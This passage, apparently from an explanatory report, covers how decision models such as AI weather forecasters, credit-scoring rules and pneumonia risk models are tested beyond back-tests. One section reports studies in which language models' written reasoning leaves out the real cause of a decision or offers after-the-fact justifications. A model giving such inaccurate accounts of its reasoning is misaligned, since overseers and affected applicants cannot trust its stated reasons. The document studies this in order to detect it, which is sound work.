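Nothing in the models' output showed that their forecasts were wrong. All 255 forecasts came from models with the same gap in their training, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right, though forecasters often take close agreement as a reason for confidence. Ordinary test scores did not reveal the problem either. These models did about as well as those trained on the full set at forecasting global weather, cyclone paths and storms of Categories 1 and 2. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, note that cyclones occupy only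 about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. A model whose average error doubled at those points and stayed the same elsewhere would have an overall average error only 0.5% higher.

A shortage of data was not the cause, since the random-removal models had lost just as much of the record. The failed models had also been trained on many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, so low pressure was not new to them. Those storms didn't help, probably because their energy source is different. They get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released when water vapour condenses.

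Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong storms from either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic still forecast that all the test storms in the excluded ocean would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the models did about as well as those trained on the full set.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law called gradient-wind balance. In a mature cyclone, the inward force from the difference in pressure should roughly match the two effects that push the air outward:

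g × (∂Z/∂r) = V²/r + f × V.

V is the wind speed around the storm, r the distance from its centre, Z the height at which the air has a given pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a term for the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this law whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones, so the violation doesn't explain why only one group failed to forecast their strength. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes similar violations in two later models, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, across roughly 200 storms, although the forecast winds often looked realistic.

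### Newer models and broken records

Sun and colleagues tested one model and one kind of extreme weather. They expected the result to apply to other AI weather models, which learn in much the same way, but training each of those models 25 times would have taken far more computing power. Later studies have tested already trained models on record-breaking weather.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond anything in the ERA5 dataset for that place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The AI models mostly had smaller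 errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better on records at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to how far the weather went beyond the previous record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that much of this pattern would appear even without such a problem. These AI models give a single forecast and learn by minimising squared error, which pushes them towards the average of the possible outcomes. For example, a town's July record might be 41°C, and the temperature five days from now might be equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42°C. Although 40°C is the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, testers who look only at days when the record fell will find it two degrees too low every time. The error is generally larger on hotter record-breaking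 days.

Scoring only the days when records were set also ignores false alarms. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and HRES in several ways. Zhang also led the earlier study. HRES tended to win when they scored only records that occurred, and the AI models generally won on scores that included false alarms. HRES predicted extremes more often, so false alarms made up most of its error, while the AI models mostly missed events. None of the scores is neutral. For example, one can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which favours forecasts that predict fewer extremes. The earlier study had tried to allow for false alarms by looking at cases in which the forecast itself broke the record, and HRES had still done better.

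Newer AI systems produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts, instead of one average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat in 2022. For forecasts made three days ahead, their Brier scores for whether a record would be broken were 21% and 24% better than those of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. Of the heat records that occurred, 39–45% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11–21% for WeatherGen and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. The physics-based ensemble missed so many partly because its forecasts were too close together. After a standard statistical correction, only 9–16% of records were hotter than all its forecasts, though the AI systems still had better scores for extremes.

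Van Velthoven and colleagues got similar results with four AI ensembles, again in 2022. The AI systems did better than the physics-based ensemble on hot and cold records at almost every forecast length. Their lead grew for the most extreme heat and shrank for the most extreme winds.

These studies are good evidence that AI weather models don't always fail when a local record is broken. They don't contradict the cyclone experiment's result, because none of them removed strong events from the training data, and a local record may be ordinary weather somewhere else. A day that breaks London's July record may be no hotter than a normal July day in Baghdad, and the training data contain many such days.

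AI weather models still have trouble forecasting the strongest winds. Chalumeau and colleagues tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, assigned a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the physics-based ensemble did. But FGN and another AI system, GenCast, forecast peak winds that were too weak in the earlier part of the forecasts, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. Even after further training on more recent operational data, the AI systems produced storms similar in strength to those in ERA5, the original training data, which understates cyclone winds. This suggests that ERA5 still influences the forecasts, but Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the similarity doesn't prove it.

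### The San Francisco power cut

Companies sometimes discover an untested condition only after their product is in public use. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets, and that some stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

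These cars had encountered dark traffic lights before. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. However, a car sometimes sends a request for confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in already congested streets.

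Suppose a company's staff can answer ten requests a minute from its cars and usually receive two, so the cars hardly wait. During a power cut, they receive 15 a minute. The backlog grows by five requests a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then will wait half an hour. If testers had simulated one car at one dark traffic light, with an answer available straight away, the car would have passed every time. To find the fault, they would have had to simulate the whole fleet, the staff and the power cut together.

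The power cut, the stopped cars and the suspension of the service are well established. The explanation for the delays comes from Waymo, which did not say how many requests there were, how long the waits lasted, how many cars stopped, or whether it had ever simulated a power cut across a large part of the city. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the tests left out the combined demand on the staff, but this is conjecture.

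Waymo said it would update its emergency procedures and give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Its testers can now include a city-wide power cut among their scenarios.

### When experience carries over

A new condition may be similar enough to a known one for a model to handle it well. In 2024 Dubai had about twice the highest rainfall in the region's training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, reports that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. The researchers who found this attribute the success to similar storms elsewhere in the training data. This agrees with the cyclone experiment, in which training on strong storms in one ocean helped models forecast strong storms in another.

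The lender could likewise look for a country that has already had a repayment halt. Suppose defaults there rose from 5% to 7% once payments resumed. The lender would then have a measurement instead of a guess, but it would still have to decide whether the two countries are alike in the ways that affect defaults. If the other government also paid people's wages during the halt, 7% may be far too low for a country that didn't.

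Judging the similarity of two conditions by a single figure can be misleading. Storms outside the tropics had the same low pressure as strong cyclones but did not help forecast them. Sun and colleagues could explain this because meteorologists already understood how the two kinds of storm work. Without such knowledge, testers may learn whether two conditions are similar only after the new one occurs.

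### New combinations of known parts

Simulations can also create new conditions by combining events that have happened before. If a simulator includes 20 events that can each happen or not, such as a rise in interest rates or the closure of a large employer, it can produce 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Ten years of records will contain very few of them. A combination can do more harm than its events would separately, for example when a recession reduces borrowers' incomes while a fall in used-car prices reduces what the lender can recover from car loans.

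In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) use a weather model to search for extreme storms that could have happened. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and looked for small changes to its starting conditions that would give it a path like Hurricane Sandy's. Sandy made an unusual westward turn in 2012 and struck the US east coast. The altered Fiona followed a similar path, and its lowest pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. The method also worked for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

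Emergency planners can use such a storm to see which roads would flood. But the search doesn't show how often to expect a storm like it, just as adaptive stress testing doesn't show how often to expect the crashes it finds. The altered storm is also only as realistic as the weather model that produced it.

Simulators that learn from data may also be limited by that data. Sun and colleagues warn that an AI climate model trained on a few decades of weather may not give reliable statistics on stronger storms, even if it generates thousands of years of artificial weather. Those extra years come from the patterns in the original decades, so they may add little information about conditions those decades didn't include.

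*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a program that generates artificial storms, and calls it an open question whether models can produce events more extreme than any in their training data. Splitting the data randomly into training and test sets doesn't test this directly, because both sets can contain equally extreme storms. A harder test is to leave the most extreme storms out of the training data, as Sun and colleagues did, and see whether the generator still produces storms of that strength. Even if it does, users need other evidence that it produces them at the right rate.

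### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

In a stress test, analysts choose a severe condition and calculate what would happen, whether or not they think it likely. Suppose the lender has €50 million in loans and loses 60% of the value of each loan that defaults. It earns €3 million a year before these losses and has €2 million of capital to absorb a bad year. With a default rate of d, its losses in millions of euros are

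50 × 0.6 × d = 30 × d.

At the usual rate of 5%, the lender loses €1.5 million to defaults and still makes a profit of €1.5 million. The analysts then test it against 12% unemployment. Under the first analyst's formula, 12% of borrowers default and losses come to €3.6 million. The lender uses up €0.6 million of its capital and survives. Under the second analyst's formula, 22% default, losses reach €6.6 million, and the lender goes bankrupt.

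The stress test makes the lender consider a condition that isn't in its records, and it shows how much depends on which analyst is right. The test doesn't settle that question, because both formulas fit the records. A test using only the first formula would have indicated that the lender was safe.

A reverse stress test starts with the failure and works backwards to what could cause it. The lender goes bankrupt when its losses exceed its income and capital together, which come to €5 million. That happens when

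30 × d > 5, so d > 16.7%.

The analysts then look for anything that could push defaults above 16.7%, such as a deep recession or a fraud that gets thousands of bad applications past the model. Smaller problems could also combine to ruin the lender. If it lost 80% of each bad loan instead of 60%, a default rate of 12.5% would be enough.

The analysts can also work backwards from a possible change in the model's decisions, which can suggest conditions that a list of past crises would not. They might ask what could make the model approve everyone it now refuses, and find that this would happen if nobody had a missed payment on record. Somebody might then think of a repayment halt, even if there had never been one.

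A 16.7% default rate would bankrupt the lender whatever the cause, including causes nobody has thought of, as long as its income and its loss on each bad loan stayed the same. But the calculation doesn't show how likely defaults are to reach 16.7%, and analysts can list only the causes they can imagine.

### Why there is still no probability

A failure rate has to cover every situation, weighted by how often it arises. A stress test shows what happens in a condition that somebody has named. Testers can name more conditions by drawing on similar cases from elsewhere and new combinations of conditions, but they can't simulate a condition that nobody has described, look for similar cases or estimate how often it will arise.

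Statisticians do have a way to estimate how often something new will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next case will be of an unseen type at roughly

(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of cases).

Suppose the lender's staff record the causes of 250 defaults and find five causes that appear only once. The estimated chance that the next default will have a new cause is 5 / 250, or 2%. This figure may be useful for ordinary surprises, such as a borrower whose business partner disappears with the money. But the estimate assumes that future cases come independently from the same distribution as past ones. A government that halts repayments changes the distribution for every borrower on the same day, and counting the one-off causes in old records doesn't help predict when that might happen.

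## Can results alone show why a model decided as it did?

A lender can't test its model under conditions that nobody has thought of, but if it knows which inputs the model relies on, it can at least guess which changes would make the model less accurate. A model that relies on missed payments, for example, will make errors when no payments are due. Back-test scores don't show which inputs a model relies on, because models that rely on quite different inputs can score the same. Testers can find out some of this by changing the inputs and seeing how the model's output changes.

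### Two rules with nearly the same score

Suppose the lender compares two rules on 10,000 past loans. The income rule approves people whose income has been stable for two years. The employer rule approves people whose latest employer is on a list of firms whose staff have usually repaid. Most people who work for those firms have stable incomes, so the rules disagree on only 100 applicants.

A rule is right if it approves a loan that the borrower repaid or refuses one that ended in default. On 9,900 of the loans, both rules are right or both are wrong. On each of the other 100, exactly one is right. If the income rule is right on k of those, its lead in accuracy is

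[k − (100 − k)] / 10,000,

which can't exceed 100 / 10,000, or one percentage point. If k is 55, the income rule leads by 0.1 points. Two equally good rules would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time.

Then a car plant on the list closes. The next 10,000 applications include 500 from its former workers, who have lost their stable incomes but still give the plant as their latest employer. The income rule refuses all 500, and the employer rule approves them all. If 30% of them default, the employer rule has approved 150 bad loans, a risk that its back-test did not reveal.

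Two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a study of two credit-scoring models whose predictions were identical throughout the data, although gender influenced one model's decisions and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

### The same training, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. A lender may end up with one of these models rather than another by chance, because a neural network's training usually starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed.

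Their example of an epidemic shows how data can leave the choice open. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease to β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in the outbreak, cases grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/D.

Early case counts reveal only this difference. With β = 0.2 and D = 10, the rate is 0.1, and it is also 0.1 with β = 0.6 and D = 2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is

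1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD),

which is about 15% for the first version and 1.5% for the second.

In their main experiment on images, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same recognition network 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated copies. The seed mattered much less for some other changes, such as altered brightness, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

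The researchers found a similar effect in ten models that detect diabetic eye disease. The models differed only in the random starting values used in their final training stage, yet their scores varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on pictures from types it included.

Those networks are old now, but researchers have since found the same problem in transformers, the type of network behind language models. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules fitted every training example. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly.

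All 270 models scored at least 99% on ordinary bracket strings. The researchers then tried strings such as "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but doesn't nest. Many models consistently followed one rule, either checking for equal numbers or checking for nesting. A small group went by the first bracket alone, a shortcut they had not relied on for ordinary strings. The random seed, the model's depth and the training settings all influenced which rule it learned.

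Larger models may depend less on the random seed used in training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Agreement remained weaker on infrequent words, which is a concern because testers also have the least data on rare cases. A developer who can afford to train a very large model only once has no other runs to compare it with.

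### Asthma and pneumonia

Choosing a better seed doesn't help when the misleading pattern improves the test score. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the best-known example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model produced readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients.

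The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk of death would have been much higher than average.

Suppose 5% of these patients die in intensive care and 20% would die if sent home. A model that predicts 5% will do very well in a back-test, because the patients in the test data went to intensive care too. Caruana (2022) makes this point in a set of slides, where he notes that the test set rewards a model for learning such patterns. But the back-test measures

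P(death | asthma, usual care),

and a doctor deciding whom to admit needs

P(death | asthma, sent home).

If the hospital sent 1,000 asthma patients home because the model rated them low-risk, 200 would die instead of 50. Reweighting the old records wouldn't reveal the extra deaths if those records contained hardly any asthma patients whom doctors had sent home.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset, the area under the ROC curve was 0.86 for a neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma pattern, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually intensive care, so a network might have learned to rate them as low-risk. They chose logistic regression instead.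 It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing a single number.

### Changing one input at a time

The researchers could have looked for the asthma pattern without readable rules. They could have taken each patient's record, switched asthma from "no" to "yes", and run the neural network again. If the predicted risk fell, the network had learned the pattern. This is a true experiment, because the tester changes one input and holds the others fixed, so only that input can have caused the change in the output. Write f for the model, x for the input under test and z for all the others. The effect of changing x to x′ is

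f(x′, z) − f(x, z).

The tester doesn't need to know what happened to the patient, so the method also works on simulated cases and on people the lender refused. It can also tell the lender's two rules apart, because replacing a listed employer with an unlisted one, while leaving income alone, always changes the employer rule's decision but never the income rule's.

D'Amour and colleagues ran such a test on models that predict acute kidney injury in hospital patients, using the records of 703,782 people. They trained 15 models, using five random seeds for each of three network designs, and all 15 scored similarly on the ordinary test data. They then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes mostly affect signs of how a hospital works, such as when staff order tests, though kidney function also varies somewhat during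 the day.

The models' performance fell by different amounts. Two models differed only in their random seeds, yet one was far more sensitive than the other, and the two mostly flipped decisions for different patients or times. In a preliminary follow-up, a model trained without the time of day scored just as well on ordinary data, so the developers could stop the model from relying on it with no apparent loss of performance.

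Testers can do the same with a language model by keeping the facts of a case and changing the wording. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) takes this approach and cites earlier audits in which language models assessing loans treated otherwise identical applicants differently. It also cites evidence that language models judge speakers of African American English more harshly, a bias that doesn't appear when the prompt states the speaker's race. A lender that tested its model only by changing the stated race could wrongly conclude that the model was fair.

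A language model may also change its answer when a tester repeats the question or reorders the options. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* therefore measures this variation on the same scale as differences between groups. If reordering the options flips 6% of the lender's decisions and changing the applicant's dialect flips 7%, the test gives little evidence of bias against the dialect.

### Where single changes mislead

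Suppose a model approves only applicants who have a stable income or a listed employer, and one applicant has both. The model would reject her if analysts removed both inputs, but it still approves her if they remove only one. Analysts who test the inputs one at a time might therefore wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Testers can address this by changing several inputs at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The pneumonia data have 46 inputs, which form 1,035 pairs. If each input had only two possible values, there would be 2⁴⁶ combinations, or about 70 trillion. Testers have to choose which ones to try, and they may leave out the one that matters.

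Related inputs also make it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. If analysts change a surgeon's employer from a hospital to a car wash but leave her salary alone, they create an applicant unlike anyone in the records. The model had no similar examples in training, so its output may be a poor guide to how it decides about real people. If the analysts lower her salary to match, they can't tell which change affected the decision.

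D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 simple models to predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants tend to occur together, so each model used a different selection from the same groups of variants. All the models predicted eye pressure about equally well for British people. Their performance varied far more for people the study classed as non-British, and their scores on the two populations had a rank correlation of only 0.135. Inspecting one of these models shows which variants it uses, but not which variant in a group actually affects eye pressure.

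An input-change test also provides evidence only about the model. It can show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but a person has to know that asthma patients received intensive care to see that using the prediction to decide admissions would be dangerous.

### Explanation methods

Many developers use feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs. A lender might see, for example, that income added three points to an applicant's risk. Two popular versions, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are complete, meaning the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and an average one.

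Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this property can make the shares useless for a question that applicants often ask. A model with a single input, income, shows why. Its attribution has to be

f(x) − average of f.

Suppose an applicant's predicted risk is 6%, the average is 5%, and an attribution method assigns the 1-point difference to her income. Earning €1,000 more would lower her predicted risk to 5.5% in one model but raise it to 6.5% in another. The attribution is the same for both models, so she can't learn from it whether a higher income would help.

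The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. For models as flexible as most neural networks, users can't count on these methods to do better than random guessing at predicting how the model responds to a change in its inputs. This applies to newer networks too, but not to models that meet stronger assumptions, such as a simple linear scorecard, where the attributions are reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that testers can get a better answer by running the model many times with altered inputs.

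In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks on five datasets and compared feature attributions where networks made the same prediction. They found that networks with similar scores could rely on different features. They used four attribution methods and caution that the attributions are not causal claims about how the networks work. The kidney experiment is stronger evidence of such differences because D'Amour and colleagues changed the inputs.

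Another approach is to build a model that people can read. Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a model that adds up separate contributions:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for pairs of inputs.

Doctors can view each contribution as a graph and erase or redraw it. On 4,352 test patients, the model's area under the ROC curve was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which combine many decision trees. The model had learned the asthma pattern again. Its graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that early or intensive treatment explained those patterns too.

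Readable models become harder to read as they grow. A second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues explained its predictions for three patients by showing the six terms that added most to each patient's predicted risk. A problem in one of the other terms could easily go unnoticed.

### Looking inside a network

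Researchers also study a network's internal activity directly. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked at attention, the weight that parts of a transformer give to each item in the input. In some of the 270 bracket models, attention followed the places where a string broke the nesting rule. This pattern was visible on ordinary strings, where both rules give the same answer, and a model that showed it would usually follow the nesting rule on the new strings.

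A back-test could not have provided that prediction, since every model passed. But when the researchers switched off the relevant parts of the network, they found that some of those parts had been working against the nesting rule. The pattern was a useful sign of which rule a model had learned, even where it wasn't how the model applied the rule.

The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept. They knew both candidate rules in advance and could look for a correlation across hundreds of models. A lender with one model and no list of candidate rules has a much harder task.

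### A language model's stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer.

Changing the inputs is one way to check the model's written reasoning. Suppose the lender adds a note to 1,000 applications saying that a colleague "has a bad feeling about this one". The model now refuses 200 people it had approved without the note, and hardly any decisions change when the lender reruns the same applications unchanged. If the written reasoning mentions the note in only 50 of those refusals, it omits an important cause in most of the other 150.

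*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews other methods. In one, researchers cut a model's reasoning short, insert mistakes into it or reword it, then check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after they remove most of the reasoning, the model probably didn't depend on it. The review also cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than similar non-reasoning models. That comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions.

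*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) likewise concludes that such models do better but aren't entirely faithful. One warning sign is giving the same answer to contradictory questions. The lender could ask whether applicant A is a safer borrower than B, and then whether B is safer than A. If the model answers yes both times with plausible reasons, at least one set of reasons is probably a justification for an answer it would have given anyway.

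The three reasoning models compared on exam questions date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more faithful or less so. A lender would have to test its own model on its own applications.

### When people are owed a reason

American law gives refused applicants a right to the lender's specific reasons. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. It therefore can't defend a refusal by pointing to a good back-test. If it takes its reasons from an attribution method, it may tell someone that her income counted against her when a higher income would not have changed the decision. With an input-change test, it can tell her something she can act on, for example that the model would have approved her if her monthly debt payments had been €200 lower.

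The reasons for a decision matter to the 100 people on whom the lender's two rules disagree. If the rules are equally accurate, each person's result depends on which one the lender happened to choose. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that someone refused a loan by one model may have grounds to object if an equally accurate model would have approved it. The paper proposes giving up a little accuracy to reduce disagreements between models.

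The lender could also retrain its model 20 times on different samples of its records and send an application to a loan officer whenever the versions disagree. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) uses a related measure, self-consistency, for models that predict reoffending. But versions that agree can still share a fault. If the pneumonia model had been retrained 20 times in this way, every version would probably have rated asthma patients as low-risk.

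### When good results may be enough

Some people think requiring a model to explain its decisions asks too much of it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and they had good grounds because patients got better. Human explanations are imperfect too. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people who think out loud often give some insight into their reasoning, but not always. For example, a loan officer who sincerely cites an applicant's income may have reacted to something else.

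This argument is strongest when the results come from using the model as it will be used in practice. A randomised trial of the pneumonia model would have exposed the asthma problem even if nobody understood the network, because more of the asthma patients sent home on its advice would have died. The researchers wanted to understand the model before running a trial because of the risk of such deaths. A company that ranks shops for its customers can rely on trials more freely, since it loses only a few orders from a bad ranking.

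For some purposes, the back-test is close enough to the intended use. In his slides, Caruana describes the pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under usual care can leave the asthma pattern in. It would need to know the reason for the pattern only if hospitals stopped sending asthma patients straight to intensive care.

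## What other checks are used alongside back-tests and simulations?

Most organisations also use other checks before putting a decision model to full use. They usually have experts question its design, then let it handle a small number of real cases and watch the results. These checks catch some faults that back-tests and simulations miss, but they take time, and some put real money or people at risk.

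### Guidance for American banks

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, pairs outcomes analysis with a review of conceptual soundness. Outcomes analysis, which includes back-testing, compares a model's outputs with what happened. In the review of conceptual soundness, experts judge whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. The bank then monitors the model for as long as it stays in use.

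A conceptual review can find a fault even in a model with an excellent back-test. Someone reviewing the lender's model could work out what it would do if no payments were due, without data from a repayment halt. A doctor reviewing the pneumonia model could have asked why asthma lowered the predicted risk. For models too complex to check against a theory, the agencies suggest interpretability measures or a comparison with other models, although explanation methods can mislead and a second model may share the fault.

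The agencies want reviewers to have enough expertise and independence to criticise a model, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Such a review takes skilled staff time and still depends on somebody asking the right question. The agencies accept that "material model risk can remain" after rigorous validation, and advise users to supplement a model's output with other information.

Banks don't have to follow the guidance. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which are far larger than a lender with €50 million in loans. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a companion bulletin from the OCC, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

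SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI, which produces material such as text, and agentic AI, which acts on a user's behalf. The agencies consider both too new and fast-changing to include. The guidance therefore covers an ordinary credit-scoring model but not a language model that assesses a café's loan application.

On 4 November, the OCC issued its bank examiners a framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), that fills part of this gap. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC ranks AI uses by the consequences of failure, not by technical sophistication. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second-highest. The framework creates no enforceable requirements either.

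### Shadow running

In shadow running, a new model receives live cases and records what it would have decided, while the existing process makes the actual decisions. This removes one source of look-ahead leakage, because the outcomes don't exist yet. It also tests the model on data as they arrive, before anyone corrects them.

Suppose the lender's staff phone employers to check applicants' incomes and then correct the files. The back-test used the corrected incomes, but the live model sees the applicants' own figures, which tend to be higher. It approved 60% of applications in the back-test and approves 69% of the 833 that arrive in its first month of shadow running. The standard error of the monthly rate is

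√(0.6 × 0.4 / 833) ≈ 1.7 percentage points,

so the difference is more than five standard errors and is very unlikely to be chance. The analysts can start looking for the cause after a month, long before any of the loans could have run for a year.

Yu and colleagues did something much like a shadow run when they ran trading methods with simulated money on a live exchange, and most of the profits from the back-tests disappeared. During a shadow run, the lender risks no money on the new model, but it pays to operate two processes and has to wait. It still doesn't learn whether applicants its staff refused would have repaid, or how people would respond to the model's decisions.

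A shadow run also applies only to the version the lender tested. The law firm Steptoe, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), reports the OCC's concern that validating a system once may not be enough if it changes through updates or new prompts. If a supplier updates a language model every month, the results of a two-month shadow run will always be partly out of date.

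### Limited release and randomised comparison

The lender could next let the model decide 5% of its 10,000 applications a year. If the model approves 300 of those 500 for loans of €5,000 each, the lender will have lent €1.5 million. It loses 60% of each bad loan, so even if all 300 borrowers defaulted, it would lose €0.9 million, less than half of its €2 million in capital. That limit holds whatever causes the defaults, even a condition nobody has thought of, although the same condition might also damage the lender's other loans.

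Unlike a back-test, a limited release shows how real applicants react to the model's decisions, but it may not show what happens at full scale. Dishonest brokers have little reason to study a model that decides one application in twenty, but they may learn how to get bad applications past it once it decides them all. A small release can also miss rare failures. By the rule of three, a fault that affects none of the 300 loans in the release could still affect 1% of loans overall.

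The lender must also choose which applications the model decides. If managers give it the simplest ones, its results will look too good. A randomised comparison, like the A/B tests that online businesses run, avoids this problem but takes a lot of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between default rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

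approved loans. For rates of 5% and 6%, n is about 8,100. The lender makes 6,000 loans a year, so it would need 2.7 years to make enough loans and another year to see how the last ones turn out. For rates of 5% and 10%, it would need only about 430 loans in each group. An experiment can therefore expose a serious fault fairly soon, but the economy may have changed by the time it reveals a small one.

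The lender should compare profit per application as well, because a model could achieve a very low default rate by refusing almost everyone.

### Why monitoring results is slow

Once the model is in full use, the lender can monitor both its inputs and its results. Changes in the inputs show up within weeks. Many lenders measure them with the population stability index:

PSI = (a₁ − e₁) × ln(a₁ / e₁) + … + (aₖ − eₖ) × ln(aₖ / eₖ),

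where e₁ to eₖ are the shares of applicants in each of k groups in the training data, and a₁ to aₖ are the shares now. A common rule of thumb is to investigate an index above 0.1 and to treat one above 0.25 as a major change.

Take the model for second loans, which relies on missed payments. In its training data, 20% of customers had missed a payment in the past six months. Partway through a repayment halt, that share might drop to 8%, which gives an index of

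(0.08 − 0.20) × ln(0.08 / 0.20) + (0.92 − 0.80) × ln(0.92 / 0.80) ≈ 0.13.

When the share reaches 2%, the index is 0.45. The lender would have a clear warning even if nobody had imagined a repayment halt when building the monitor. But the index shows only that the applicants have changed. An advertising campaign that brings in younger people could raise it just as much without making the model less accurate.

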